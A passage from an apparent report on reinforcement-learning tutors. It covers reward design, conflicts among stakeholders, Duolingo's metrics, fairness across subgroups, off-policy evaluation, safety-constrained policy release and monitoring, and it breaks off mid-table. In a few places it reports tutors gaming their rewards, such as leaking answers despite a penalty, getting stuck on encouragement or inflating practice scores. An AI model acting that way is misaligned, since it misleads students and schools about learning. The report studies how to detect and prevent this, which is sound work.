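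The objection to a tutor that makes every study decision is that students get no practice in making those decisions themselves. Atkinson measured vocabulary and Poulidis measured chess skill, but neither tested whether students had become better at planning their own study. A fair test would then give a new subject to both the tutor's students and those who had made their own decisions, with every kind of help available, and see which group used the help more sensibly. If the tutor's students asked for every answer, their higher scores in the first subject would look less impressive.

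But practice in deciding isn't enough by itself. The chess players had 12 weeks of it, and their use of the button more than doubled. Their profile pages showed how many tips they had used, but not how much better they would have played without them. Students may need to be taught how to ask for help, and software can apparently do some of this. In *HelpCoach* (2026), a program that guided students' requests to an AI improved knowledge retention by 1.9, compared with 0.3 for the baseline, although students' ratings of their own self-regulation didn't differ. *Phase-Specific Effects of AI in Self-Regulated Learning* pools 35 studies and finds a positive effect of about half a standard deviation on how students manage their learning.

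Students could also set limits for themselves. When the researchers asked the chess players what training they would prefer in future, 40% of the button group chose to have no tips at all, the most popular answer. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second wait before each hint or a maximum number per session, and a student could choose either one at the start of term. This becomes difficult when the student changes their mind the night before an exam. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The assistant must either override what she wants now or make her first request useless.

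Age affects how much of this a tutor should decide. Few people think a seven-year-old should plan the arithmetic curriculum, but an adult who wants a quick answer to meet a deadline may have weighed the drawbacks. The case for overruling students is therefore strongest for children, who are also least able to refuse. Abdelghani and colleagues obtained written consent from both the students and their guardians, and Rotter and colleagues accepted only adults. A school that adopts a tutor for a whole class may not offer pupils a similar choice. Students who agree to use a tutor haven't given informed consent to its influence unless someone has explained what its reward encourages.

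A strict tutor also has a practical problem, because students can leave for a chatbot that gives them answers. One of Rotter's students, who had no AI in the laboratory, said they might have used it if they had been alone in their room with a deadline. The chess results give a rough idea of how many students would have to leave to cancel a strict tutor's advantage. If those who stay gain 64% and those who leave gain nothing, the average gain falls below the button group's 30% only when more than 53% leave. Homework may be quite different, because a student with an assignment due has a more obvious reason to cheat than a chess player in training.

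### Showing the estimates and sharing the choice

Designers have tried sharing control between the tutor and the student by letting the student choose a skill while the program picks a problem that uses it. Designers can also show students the tutor's estimates of what they know. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (Borchers, Ooge and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with six American middle schoolers about mock-ups of a mathematics app with both features. The estimates came from knowledge tracing, and the designs did not use reinforcement learning.

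The pupils strongly preferred having a choice, partly so that they could do easier work when they were tired. Some also wanted limits on that choice, and one said the tutor should "force you to do something good" when a student picks sums like 1 + 1. When pupils saw only the current estimates of their skills, they tended to pick their weakest ones. When the app also predicted how each estimate would change, they paid more attention to skills they were close to mastering, and four of the six pupils often chose to avoid a fall. One expected never to pick a skill again if the app predicted a drop.

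Like a policy that earns a point for every skill past 0.95, these pupils had started trying to raise a number, and it influenced what they wanted to practise. Six interviews about a mock-up can't show that this lasts, but they suggest that a display can shape students' aims even when no program has learned to do so.

*Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026) examined how much unnecessary practice such caution could cause. It simulated students choosing skills in an equation-solving tutor, with the difficulty of each skill based on real pupils' records. Students who always chose the skill with the least to lose did about 30 practice steps on skills they had already mastered, compared with fewer than two on average for seven other strategies. When the program offered only unmastered skills close to the threshold,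 the cautious students also did fewer than two extra steps. The limit hardly affected most of the other strategies, so it left sensible students free to choose.

The simulation counts all practice after mastery as waste because its students, like Hallmark's, never forget. They also have no feelings about being restricted and never get bored or quit.

Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, report gains in children's performance and motivation with a working tutor called ZPDES, which uses a bandit algorithm to select exercises but also lets children make some choices. This is more encouraging than a simulation, but it doesn't show whether children who share decisions with a tutor later make better ones alone.

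## Who gains from each objective

Even pupils who choose their own exercises don't choose the objective the tutor is trained to maximize. That objective affects at least eight parties, most of whom had no part in choosing it.

| Party | What it wants | What it can measure | Power over the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student today | To learn, pass, enjoy the work or get it over with | Effort, enjoyment, recent marks | Can quit, rate the tutor or play along |
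| The same student years later | Knowledge and study habits that lasted | What they can still do | None |
| Classmates | A fair share of attention | Little beyond their own marks | None, though their records may train the policy |
| Parents | Progress and a contented child | School reports, time at the screen | Can cancel a home subscription or complain to a school |
| Teachers | A class that is ready for the next lesson | Classwork, questions, the tutor's reports | Can limit or ignore the tutor |
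| Schools | Good results for the money | Exam results, logins | Choose the product and negotiate the contract |
| The company | Income, growth and a good reputation | Every click, until the student leaves | Writes the reward |
| The state | Educated citizens | Public exam results, and eventually earnings | Sets exams, funding and legal duties |

A student's future self has the most at stake but no influence over the tutoring, which is over by the time the student finds out what they can still do. Others have to act for that future student, and each has only part of the evidence. A school has the exam results but can't easily tell how much the tutor contributed to them. The company has detailed records of the tutoring but often no later results.

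Teachers can sometimes override what a reward favors without changing the reward itself. The logic instructors in Shen's study did this when they required at least one problem in every level, even though examples were quicker. A state can do this on a much larger scale through public exams, because whatever it tests becomes worth teaching.

A reward that counts one student at a time leaves out classmates, even though they compete for the same help. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* examines a rule, set by people rather than learned, for sharing human tutors among pupils who use tutoring software. The tutors approach lower-performing pupils and wait for higher-performing ones to ask. This gives lower-performing pupils priority when help is scarce, a choice that can't be detected from any single pupil's score.

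A designer can give several parties a say in one reward. Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, trained a guide that chatted with real children in grades 3 to 5 as they worked out the volume of a box of chocolates. It replied with a hint, a guided prompt, encouragement or a smiley face. The children took an eight-question test before and after, and the reward was

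questions newly right − 0.013 × hints + 0.1 × clicks on "helpful" − 8 (if the child quit)

This reward counts the child's opinion directly, and ten clicks on "helpful" are worth as much as one newly correct answer. The penalty for quitting equals the value of the whole test. The penalty for hints is so small that it takes 77 of them to cancel one correct answer. The reward doesn't measure what the child knows a month later.

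The policy also kept learning as children used it, through 28 updates that each used data from about ten children. The first children therefore got a barely trained guide, and their results helped train the one that later children used.

### Three activities and three winners

Suppose a tutor can assign a game, an exam drill or a hard project, with these invented results:

| | Game | Exam drill | Hard project |
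|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Points on next week's test | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Points of ability a year later | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Given a choice between a game, a drill and a project, a tutoring policy rewarded for minutes of use assigns the game, one rewarded for next week's test score assigns the drill, and one rewarded for ability a year later assigns the project.

Mixing the measures doesn't settle the matter. If the designer simply adds up each column, the game gets 22, the drill 15 and the project 14. The game wins because minutes come in bigger numbers than test points, the same problem with units as in Olukola and Rahimi's mixed reward. If the designer first rescales each measure so that the best activity scores 1, the totals become

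game: 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5

drill: 0.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.75

project: 0.4 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.9

Now the project wins, and both designers could truthfully say they weighted the three measures equally. In many companies the same few engineers probably choose both the units and the weights.

Suppose next that nobody tests the students a year later. The reward can then include only minutes and next week's test. If a test point is worth 1 and a minute is worth m, the game scores 20m + 1, the drill 10m + 4 and the project 8m + 2. The drill scores highest when m is below 0.3, and the game scores highest when m is above 0.3. The project always scores lower than the drill, however much everyone involved cares about lasting ability.

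If the later test exists and the designer ignores minutes, the project is better than the drill once a point of later ability is worth more than two-thirds of a point on next week's test. A parent might think later ability is obviously worth that much, but a head teacher whose school faces a public ranking in June might not.

Fixing the length of the lesson removes one of these conflicts. In a 40-minute class, students could do two games, four drills or five projects, and each plan would earn the same reward for minutes. The drills would still do best on next week's test, with 16 points to the projects' 10, and the projects would still do best on later ability, with 20 points to the drills' 4.

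The example assumes that a policy finds whatever earns the most reward, which isn't always true. In a project at Stanford University, two students trained policies to teach personal finance to three kinds of simulated student. For each kind, they used the same 10,002 recorded sessions and changed only the reward. One version rewarded quiz answers, another rewarded success on problems that combined several concepts, and a third rewarded whatever a language-model judge rated as better teaching.

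The first two rewards produced almost the same lessons. The judge's reward changed them considerably, spreading practice over more concepts for two kinds of simulated student and over fewer for the third. For the first two kinds, the policy trained on the judge's preferences got better quiz results than the policy trained on quizzes (0.44 against 0.34, and 0.52 against 0.43). The quiz-trained policies did about as well as programs that only imitated the records, so training had not found the best way to raise their reward. The project is good evidence that changing a reward can change what a tutor teaches. But basing the reward on a party's goal doesn't guarantee that the party achieves it. Real students might also respond differently.

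### Daily users at Duolingo

Publicly traded companies report numbers to investors, and those numbers influence what their staff try to raise. Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* says the company manages its business by tracking monthly and daily active users, paid subscribers, and bookings, which are roughly what customers and advertisers pay it in a period. None of these measures learning. A daily active user is anyone who engages with the app or the learning section of its website that day, so a person who does one easy lesson to keep a streak alive counts the same as one who studies for an hour.

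The letter set a goal of 100 million daily users in 2028, up from 52.7 million at the end of 2025. Duolingo had 64.9 million by the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), and had set aside $11.4 million for a staff bonus that depended on daily user growth in the fourth quarter. The bonus required growth of at least 25%, according to Webull's *Duolingo (DUOL) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Daily users grew 29% in the third quarter, and the company expected about the same growth in the fourth.

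The goal shapes the app through A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a changed version and the company compares them with everyone else. Duolingo runs hundreds of these a week, and its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said they had mainly improved retention, as Sanders (2026) reports in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. This isn't reinforcement learning, because people decide what to try and what to keep, although the app's notification algorithm automates a small part of this work. The effect is similar because the company keeps changes that raise the chosen number.

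Pulse 2.0 reports that Duolingo keeps changes that improve retention, learning outcomes or income. Retention is much easier to test than learning, since one of the company's main indicators is the share of current daily users who return the next day, which had reached 84%.

Duolingo also had to choose between bookings and user growth. It had increased bookings per user mainly by adding what the letter calls "small amounts of friction", such as more advertisements and subscription offers. It came to believe that this friction was slowing the growth of daily users, and in February 2026 it gave up an estimated $50 million or more in bookings to reduce it. Free users gained from the decision because their irritation had begun to affect a number the company was tracking. The same reports would not have revealed the irritation if it had affected only how much users learned.

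Investors care about these numbers, and 24/7 Wall St. notes several lawsuits accusing the company of misleading shareholders about trends in user growth.

### Half-hour targets and payment by results

A school that buys a tutor has different reasons to rely on a proxy. It must decide whether to renew the licence before it can know what pupils will remember, while the vendor's usage records are available immediately. The school can often compare those records with a target. For example, the provider of the reading tutor in Robinson's trials says benefits typically begin at half an hour of use a week.

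A weekly minimum of 30 minutes is sensible if pupils hardly use the software, but it becomes a problem when the vendor's contract depends on it. In the invented example, a pupil willing to do two activities a week reaches 40 minutes with games, 20 with drills and 16 with projects. A vendor that needs pupils to pass 30 minutes therefore has a reason to train its policy to favour games, even if nobody at the company or the school wants pupils to learn less.

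The school could pay for test results instead. That would rule out the game, but the contract would still affect which pupils the tutor helped. Suppose the school pays $100 for each pupil who reaches 50 on next week's test, and three pupils would otherwise score 20, 48 and 80. A drill that raises each score by four points earns the vendor $100 for the pupil on 48 and nothing for the other two. A policy trained to raise the vendor's income would give the pupil on 48 as much help as it could. Paying for the average gain would remove the threshold at 50, but Atkinson's calculations suggest that it could direct more time to quick learners.

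A school can also hold back part of the payment until a later test. Say it pays 60 cents for each point on next week's test and 40 cents for each point of ability a year later:

drill: 4 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.40 = $2.80

project: 2 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.40 = $2.80

If the later test accounts for more than 40% of the rate per point, the project pays better. The vendor then has to wait a year for much of its money, and some pupils will have changed schools by then. A small company might reasonably refuse, or charge more. Large vendors can more easily afford to wait, so a contract designed to protect the future student could also reduce the number of competing vendors.

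### Which companies disclose their objectives

A buyer can't judge any of this without knowing what the policy is trained to raise. The CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit that offers free online courses, provides the best disclosure for any of the tutors discussed here. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025), Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, three of whom work at CK-12, describe how its bandit chooses which help to show after a wrong answer. For each question, an algorithm picks a training objective meant to raise success on the second attempt and performance over the whole practice session. A session normally ends after ten correct answers, so an outsider can see that the reward doesn't depend on what the student remembers a week later.

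Commercial companies have disclosed parts of their systems. Duolingo published the reward for its notifications. The paper on the trial with Dutch pupils lists the weights in a reward tested on Futurewhiz's chatbot, which show that the reward penalised curiosity. Both disclosures came in research papers about particular experiments, so a parent can't learn from them what the rest of either product is designed to increase.

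A buyer learns less from a list of goals than from a formula that weighs them against each other. A company that wants to improve retention, learning and income still has to decide whether to make a change that keeps more people coming back but teaches them slightly less. MarketBeat's *Duolingo Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that Duolingo planned to offer AI conversation practice to more subscribers and test the effects on revenue, retention and bookings for its most expensive subscription. Those measures are more informative about the decision than a general promise to teach better.

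### Who loses when the average rises

Even when a reward measures the right outcome, it usually measures the average across students. Suppose version A of a lesson raises the scores of 80 out of 100 students by three points and does nothing for the other 20. Version B raises the 80 by two points and the 20 by three. The average gain is 2.4 points for A and 2.2 for B, so a bandit that gives everyone the same version settles on A, and the 20 students gain nothing when B would have raised their scores by three points each.

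A contextual bandit could give each group the version that works better for it and raise the average to 3. It would need each student's group as an input, and it learns slowly about small groups. Only about ten of the first 50 students would come from the smaller group, so each version would get about five trials with them. Singla and colleagues list fairness across groups among the problems that designers of such programs still have to solve.

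So far, the evidence from real students is more encouraging than the example. Ruan and colleagues compared their guide with the same mathematics task without a guide or a story:

| | First study: guide | First study: no guide | Second study: guide | Second study: no guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 258 | 68 | 17 | 18 |
| Score before (out of 8) | 4.87 | 5.46 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Average improvement | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.70 | −0.22 |

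Neither difference in improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.2 and p = 0.28). Children who started with a score of 0 to 2 gained the most. With the guide, they improved by about two points in the first study and 2.3 in the second. The difference for this group was not significant in the first study. In the second, it appeared significant (p = 0.013) but was not after a correction for the number of comparisons, and the group included only seven children with the guide and five without it.

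The gain is also hard to attribute to the learned policy. The comparison group had no guide to chat with and no hints, so a guide that picked its replies at random might have helped just as much. Ruan and colleagues argue that the story alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because an earlier version with a story and ordinary hints brought no benefit.

The reward itself may have favoured these children. A child who starts with one question right can add up to seven points to the reward, while a child who starts with seven can add only one. Such a reward suits a designer who wants to help weak students. A reward for passing a high threshold would favour stronger students instead.

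Finding out whether some students lose out requires looking at what a policy does as well as at its results. In *Understanding the Impact of Reinforcement Learning Personalization on Subgroups of Students*, Nie, Reuel and Brunskill (2023) developed a way to do both in the same mathematics program, for children with different pre-test scores and levels of math anxiety. These two factors most influenced the guide's choices in the second study. High scorers were more likely to get direct hints, and anxious low scorers got more guided prompts. A school could at least discuss whether that was reasonable, which it couldn't do if it had only an average score.

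In another tutoring system, two groups of students showed no average gain, which was hidden when all students were averaged together. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) divided real students into four groups. Under an earlier policy, two of the groups, with 101 and 24 students, had average gains slightly below zero (−0.5 and −1.5, adjusted for how much room each student had to improve). When the researchers chose a policy for each group in a later term, the average gains for those two rose to 24.0 and 31.7. The improvements are large, but they come from 12 and 6 students, and the comparison is with earlier terms instead of a randomized control group.

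Personalising doesn't always help. At CK-12, everyone who gets a question wrong sees the same help, so the average could hide students who were worse off. Schmucker and colleagues found that some hints affected some students differently, but often by too little for a personalised policy to do significantly better. In Taipei, Chung and colleagues found that the gains seemed to go mainly to beginners.

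These results give little reason to assume that learned policies usually sacrifice weaker students, but they show that the effect on those students varies between tutors, so each tutor needs to be checked. Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, developed a method for identifying, before a new policy is adopted, the groups it would probably help or harm. They predict effects for groups because there is seldom enough data to predict them for individuals.

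### When a bad tutor loses customers

One objection to much of this is that companies and students usually want the same thing. A tutor that teaches nothing should eventually lose its customers, and one that teaches well should gain new ones through word of mouth, which Duolingo calls its main source of growth.

Duolingo's conversation practice is a good example. Sanders reports that the cost of an AI video call fell from about 30 cents to well under one cent. The company then moved the feature from its most expensive plan to one with about ten times as many users, after tests suggested that this would be good for revenue. Many more learners got speaking practice. The interests of learners and the company did not conflict here, but they might have if the tests had suggested that the move would reduce revenue.

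How well a revenue objective serves learners depends on how soon bad teaching costs the company money. For example, if 100 customers subscribe monthly to an entertaining app that teaches little, and all leave disappointed after 12 months, the company is paid for 1,200 months. If they subscribe instead to a demanding app that teaches well, and 60 leave after two months while 40 stay for 24, the company is paid for 1,080 months. It therefore earns more from the app that teaches little. But if satisfied learners bring in 12 more customers who stay as long, on average, as the first 100, the demanding app earns more.

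Those learners have to know that their satisfaction is justified. The Turkish students who did worse after using GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, so they would have had no reason to switch tutors or warn their friends. This is the market's greatest weakness as a check on teaching. The market works best when students can clearly test what they learned, such as by ordering dinner in Lisbon or taking a driving theory exam, and worst when they can't tell good teaching from pleasant teaching.

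The check is also weaker when the person who suffers isn't the one who pays, as with a pupil who can't cancel the school's licence. Most of Duolingo's subscription revenue comes from twelve-month plans, so a disappointed subscriber may already have paid for the year. At the end of 2025, Duolingo had about 9 paid subscribers for every 100 monthly users, yet subscriptions brought in 86% of the year's bookings. The other users can leave at any time, but the company loses less when one of them does.

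Small groups of students have the least influence. If a tutor fails to help 5% of its students and half of those leave, the company loses 2.5% of its customers, which it could easily mistake for ordinary turnover. A school is more likely to notice, because the pupils who gave up on the tutor are still in the classroom.

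## Testing a policy before and after it meets students

Developers can use off-policy evaluation to estimate how well a new tutoring policy would work before any student uses it, by analysing the records of students who had a different policy. This matters most when developers get only one attempt. Gao, Yang and Chi point out in *Get a Head Start* that people who build tutors for university courses often have to derive a policy entirely from old records and then use it on the next semester's students.

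### Reweighting old records

Suppose the old tutor gave a hint half the time, at random, and the new policy would give one 90% of the time. Some students in the records happened to get a lot of hints, so their results are good evidence about the new policy. Importance sampling gives those students more weight. With n students, the estimate is

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

where Rᵢ is the reward from student i. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the new policy would have made the same choices for that student, divided by the probability that the old one would.

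If the tutor makes only one choice per student, a student who got a hint has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one who didn't has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is correct on average and doesn't need a model of how students learn. But it requires knowing the old tutor's probabilities, and the old tutor must sometimes have taken every action the new policy might take.

Over a longer lesson, the weights multiply. A student who got ten hints in a row has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Only about one student in 1,024 would have such a record, but these students would carry about 35% of the total weight on average. Together with the students who got nine hints out of ten, they would make up about 1% of students and carry nearly three-quarters of the weight. By a standard measure, 1,000 of these logged records provide about as much information as seven records from students taught under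 the new policy.

There is also a 38% chance that 1,000 records include no student who got ten hints in a row. Suppose every student would score 60 whatever the tutor did. In data sets without a ten-hint student, the estimate for the new policy would average about 39. A developer who compares several policies this way may reject a good one because it differs a lot from the old tutor. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n would make this estimate 60, but in general it introduces a small bias.

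Importance sampling works better when a policy makes few choices. Mandel and colleagues used it to pick the policy for their fractions game, where the policy made only six choices per player. They knew the probability of each past choice because earlier players had received the concepts in random order. The chosen policy then beat both alternatives with real players.

### Several policies against several student models

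The other main approach is to fit a student model to the records and try the new policy on simulated students. This gets more out of limited data, but a policy derived from a model will usually look good when tested on the same model. In three studies, researchers relied on a single model that overestimated an adaptive policy, and the policy showed no significant benefit with real students.

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) introduced a way to reduce this risk. Developers fit several plausible student models to the records and simulate every policy on every model. The results form a table, like this one with invented scores out of 16:

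| | Knowledge tracing | Model with forgetting | Model with linked skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current order | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Policy A | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Policy B | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |

A developer who used only knowledge tracing would choose policy A. The full table favours B, which beats the current order under every model.

The method grew out of a failure with the fractions tutor described earlier. In a first experiment with over 300 pupils, its developers compared five policies and found no significant differences. Their simulations had assumed that every pupil would do 40 problems, but pupils averaged about 48 on the simplest policy and 28 or fewer on each of the others.

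Before running a second experiment, the developers added time per problem to their models. They fitted the models to records from the first experiment and from more than 1,000 earlier pupils, then simulated the policy that set the quickest problems first and skipped mastered skills. The models predicted it would raise post-test scores by 0.31 to 2.23 points out of 16. Even models that had predicted a loss from the quickest-first order alone predicted a gain when the policy also skipped mastered skills.

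The 220 real pupils showed no such gain. Those under the new policy improved by 1.55 points from pre-test to post-test, compared with 1.32 for the others, but the difference was not significant. The pupils under the new policy also had slightly lower final scores.

The developers gave two reasons. They had misjudged how long the quickest problems would take at the start of the course, and the new pupils differed from the earlier ones. They had tried to allow for such differences by fitting models to subgroups of the old data, and these models still predicted a gain. They found only afterwards that the predicted gain was much smaller for pupils from one school district.

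The matrix is still an easy way to reject policies that depend on one model's quirks, but it can't detect a mistake that all the models share. The developers came up with the quickest-first rule themselves, so the experiment is a better test of the matrix than of reinforcement learning.

### A difficulty policy learned from old answers

*Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) uses real students' records both to train and to evaluate a policy, a contextual bandit that chooses the difficulty of the next problem.

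They first put students and problems on one scale with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. A student of ability z answers a problem of difficulty d correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(z − d))

When a student answers correctly, the policy's reward is the problem's difficulty minus that of the easiest problem in the bank. When the answer is wrong, the reward is zero. The aim is to set the hardest problem that the student can still solve.

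For a student of ability 0 and a bank whose easiest problem has a difficulty of −2, a problem at −1 is worth 1 point and the student has a 73% chance of solving it, so the expected reward is 0.73. A problem at 0 is worth 2 points and the student has a 50% chance, so the expected reward is 1.00. A problem at 1 is worth 3 points and the student has a 27% chance, so the expected reward is 0.81. The middle problem has the highest expected reward, even though the student will fail it half the time.

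Oddly, this formula makes the best difficulty for a student depend on the easiest problem in the bank. For a student of ability 0, which is about average, the Rasch model and the published difficulty ranges imply an ideal success rate of about 73% on one of the four data sets and about 40% on another. Adding a few very easy problems to a bank would change the ideal level for every student. Weak students would also fail most often. If a student's ability only matches the easiest problem, the reward is highest for a problem that the student fails 78% of the time. Girard and colleagues wanted to encourage "flow", the absorption people feel when a task suits their skill, and that failure rate seems unlikely to produce it.

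They trained policies on four-fifths of the students and evaluated them on the rest. The table shows the average reward estimated by importance sampling, divided by the sum of the weights:

| Data set | Students | Existing tutor | Best learned policy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 4,066 | 0.641 | 0.686 | 7% |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 14,567 | 0.882 | 1.093 | 24% |
| RoboMission (programming) | 20,556 | 1.981 | 2.426 | 22% |
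| Pix (digital skills) | 100,000 | 2.171 | 3.016 | 39% |

Nobody has taught a student with these policies. The estimates avoid very large weights by treating each problem as a separate decision, but this ignores how one problem prepares a student for the next. The model also keeps each student's ability fixed, so it does not represent learning.

That ability estimate uses the student's whole record, including answers given after the decision being evaluated. A real tutor wouldn't have those later answers. It would have to treat a new student as average and revise the estimate as answers came in, so Girard and colleagues expect the estimate to be least accurate on the first few problems.

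The existing tutor on Pix is a useful check on the estimates because its value can be calculated more directly. Girard and colleagues calculated an average reward of 1.98 for the difficulty levels it set at the end of the sequence. Ordinary importance sampling gave 1.78, about 10% too low, and dividing by the sum of the weights gave 2.17, about 10% too high. Pix set much easier problems early on, which made the early records a poor guide to the later policy. A 10% error is smaller than the 39% increase but larger than the 7% increase on ASSISTments 2009.

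The 2009 data also show why it helps to compare a student model with reweighted records. The Rasch model predicted that the policy it rated best would earn 21% more reward than the existing tutor, but the reweighted records suggested it would earn 16% less. The model seems to have overestimated how well students would do on harder problems, and a developer who relied on simulation alone would have adopted the policy.

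Girard and colleagues warn that their reward reflects success at a suitable level of challenge "rather than a direct measure of learning gains". The 39% increase on Pix, if real, means only that students would earn more points for solving hard problems. They might also learn more, but researchers would have to test them to find out.

### Releasing a policy only if it passes a safety test

A good average estimate doesn't rule out serious harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, developed algorithms that return a new policy only when the data give enough confidence that it will not cause a harm the user has defined. The requirement is

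Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm learns from it, and g measures harm, with any value above zero unacceptable. The user also chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of returning a harmful policy.

The algorithm splits the records in two. It uses the first part to find a promising policy and the second to calculate an upper limit on the harm that policy might do. If the limit is above zero, the algorithm reports "no solution found" and the user can keep the current policy.

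For example, a school might refuse any policy that lowers weak students' average score by more than two points, and set δ at 5%. Suppose the second part of the records suggests that a new policy would raise their scores by one point, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 students, the upper limit on the loss is

−1 + 1.66 × 20/√100 = 2.3 points

so the policy fails, even though it probably helps. With 400 students, the limit is

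−1 + 1.65 × 20/√400 = 0.65 points

and the policy passes. These figures assume that every record is equally informative. With weights like those in the ten-hint example, it would take about 56,000 students to get as much information as 400 equally weighted ones provide.

Developers also can't keep adjusting a failed policy and retesting it on the same records until it passes. If 20 harmful policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

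Thomas and colleagues tested the idea with reinforcement learning on simulated insulin dosing for diabetes. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. The algorithm with the safety test never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment after one to five months of simulated data. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found a similar problem with penalties in tutoring, where their tutor kept leaking answers despite losing reward for it.

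The test covers only the harms that someone thought to define, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. A limit on lost test points wouldn't prevent a tutor from making students dependent on hints. The limit also applies to an average, so some students could still lose many points. The test also assumes that future students will resemble those in the records, one of the assumptions that failed in the fractions experiment.

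Thomas and colleagues also used the approach to prevent unfairness between groups when predicting university grades, where standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The same year, an overlapping team applied it to contextual bandits in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019). They let users define fairness themselves and proved a limit on the chance of returning a policy that violates that definition. One of their three applications was a tutoring system, for which they ran a study with real users. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that this method is hard to use on large, complex data sets and may sacrifice a lot of performance for fairness.

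For conversational tutors, the closest work is probably *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025). They applied a safety test to three small general-purpose language models rather than tutors, and measured harm with a score from another model they had trained on human judgments. A developer could do the same with a model that detects answer handover, but the guarantee would cover only what that model detects, which might not include answers given away in fragments.

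*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a method that aims to improve on a trusted existing policy with high probability and also blocks actions that could lead to states known to be unsafe. In the paper's experiments, which did not involve tutoring, blocking these actions improved both average and worst-case results, particularly when data were scarce. In teaching, it is hard to say which states are unsafe. An hour of failed problems might count as unsafe, but it could also be how some students begin to understand.

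A school that buys a tutor gets a policy that somebody else has trained. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that algorithms like those of Thomas and colleagues can certify the policies they produce but can't control an existing one, and it proposes a method that can. Without that method, a school with suitable records could still run a similar statistical test on a vendor's policy, but if the policy failed, the school could only reject it or ask the vendor to retrain it.

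### Monitoring after release

Tests on old records can't detect problems that appear only when new students use the policy. A school or company would need to keep checking after release, and four checks would cover most of the failures described so far:

| Check | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random group that stays on the old policy | Predicted gains that don't appear with new students | Harm that both policies do equally |
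| Unaided and delayed tests kept out of the reward | Answer handover and gains that fade | Lost interest or independence that doesn't affect scores |
| Results by subgroup | Losses hidden by a rising average | Harm to groups that nobody has recorded |
| The mix of actions | A policy stuck on encouragement or easy problems | Suitable-looking actions given to the wrong students |

The comparison group has to be chosen at random and taught at the same time as the students on the new policy. Comparing this year's students with last year's would mix the policy's effect with that of any change in the exam, the teachers or the software. If 500 of 10,000 students stayed on the old policy, the school would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 SD, slightly less than the gain in the Taipei trial. The school might have to assign whole classes to each policy to keep classmates from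 sharing the new tutor's help, and it would then need more students.

The school also needs to compare the two groups on a fair test. If it used the reward itself, a tutor that had learned to exploit the reward would appear to be a great success. Practice scores in Turkey made GPT Tutor look better than it was in much the same way. A delayed test would also show whether an early surrogate still predicts lasting learning under the new policy. But the school should follow up every student it assigned, because if those who miss the test are mostly students who gave up on the tutor, the results will overstate how well it works.

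Even if a test is kept out of the reward, developers may still use its results to choose between versions of a tutor. After enough rounds, this would fit the tutor to the test, much as training on it would. New questions each term would help, as would having someone other than the vendor write them.

Subgroup results need larger comparison groups than most schools would expect. If a vulnerable group makes up 5% of the 10,000 students and the school keeps 5% of that group on the old policy, it compares 475 students with 25. It could then reliably detect only a difference of about 0.57 SD, which is very large for education research. Keeping half of the group on the old policy would reduce that to 0.25 SD. Testing many groups also creates false alarms, since about one in 20 comparisons will look significant by chance even if the policy makes no difference.

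Some harm falls mainly on students who share a trait that schools don't record. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful encouragement mainly to the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible to it. A school could look for unusually large drops in individual students' scores, but it would also find students who had a bad day.

The mix of actions is the quickest thing to check because it doesn't require testing students. A count would have shown the same day that Olukola and Rahimi's simulated tutor had got stuck on encouragement. Comparing the difficulty of the assigned problems with students' ability is more informative. When Girard and colleagues did this for ASSISTments 2009, they found that strong and weak students were getting problems of much the same difficulty. For conversational tutors, someone also has to read a sample of the messages, because a count of "questions"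 would include "2+3=?" alongside questions that make a student think.

A change in the mix of tutor actions isn't proof of harm, since training is meant to change what the tutor does. If a new policy halves the number of hints, students may be struggling without help or may no longer need it. The comparison group's test scores would help distinguish the two, but only weeks or months later.

### A ladder of evidence

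Adak and colleagues provide a convenient scale for judging what such tests have established so far. They assign each of their 88 studies of language-model tutoring to the highest of five levels it reaches. The last column counts only the 15 that trained or optimised a model specifically for tutoring, by reinforcement learning or another method:

| Level | Strongest kind of evidence | All studies | Studies that trained a tutor |
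|---|---|---|---|
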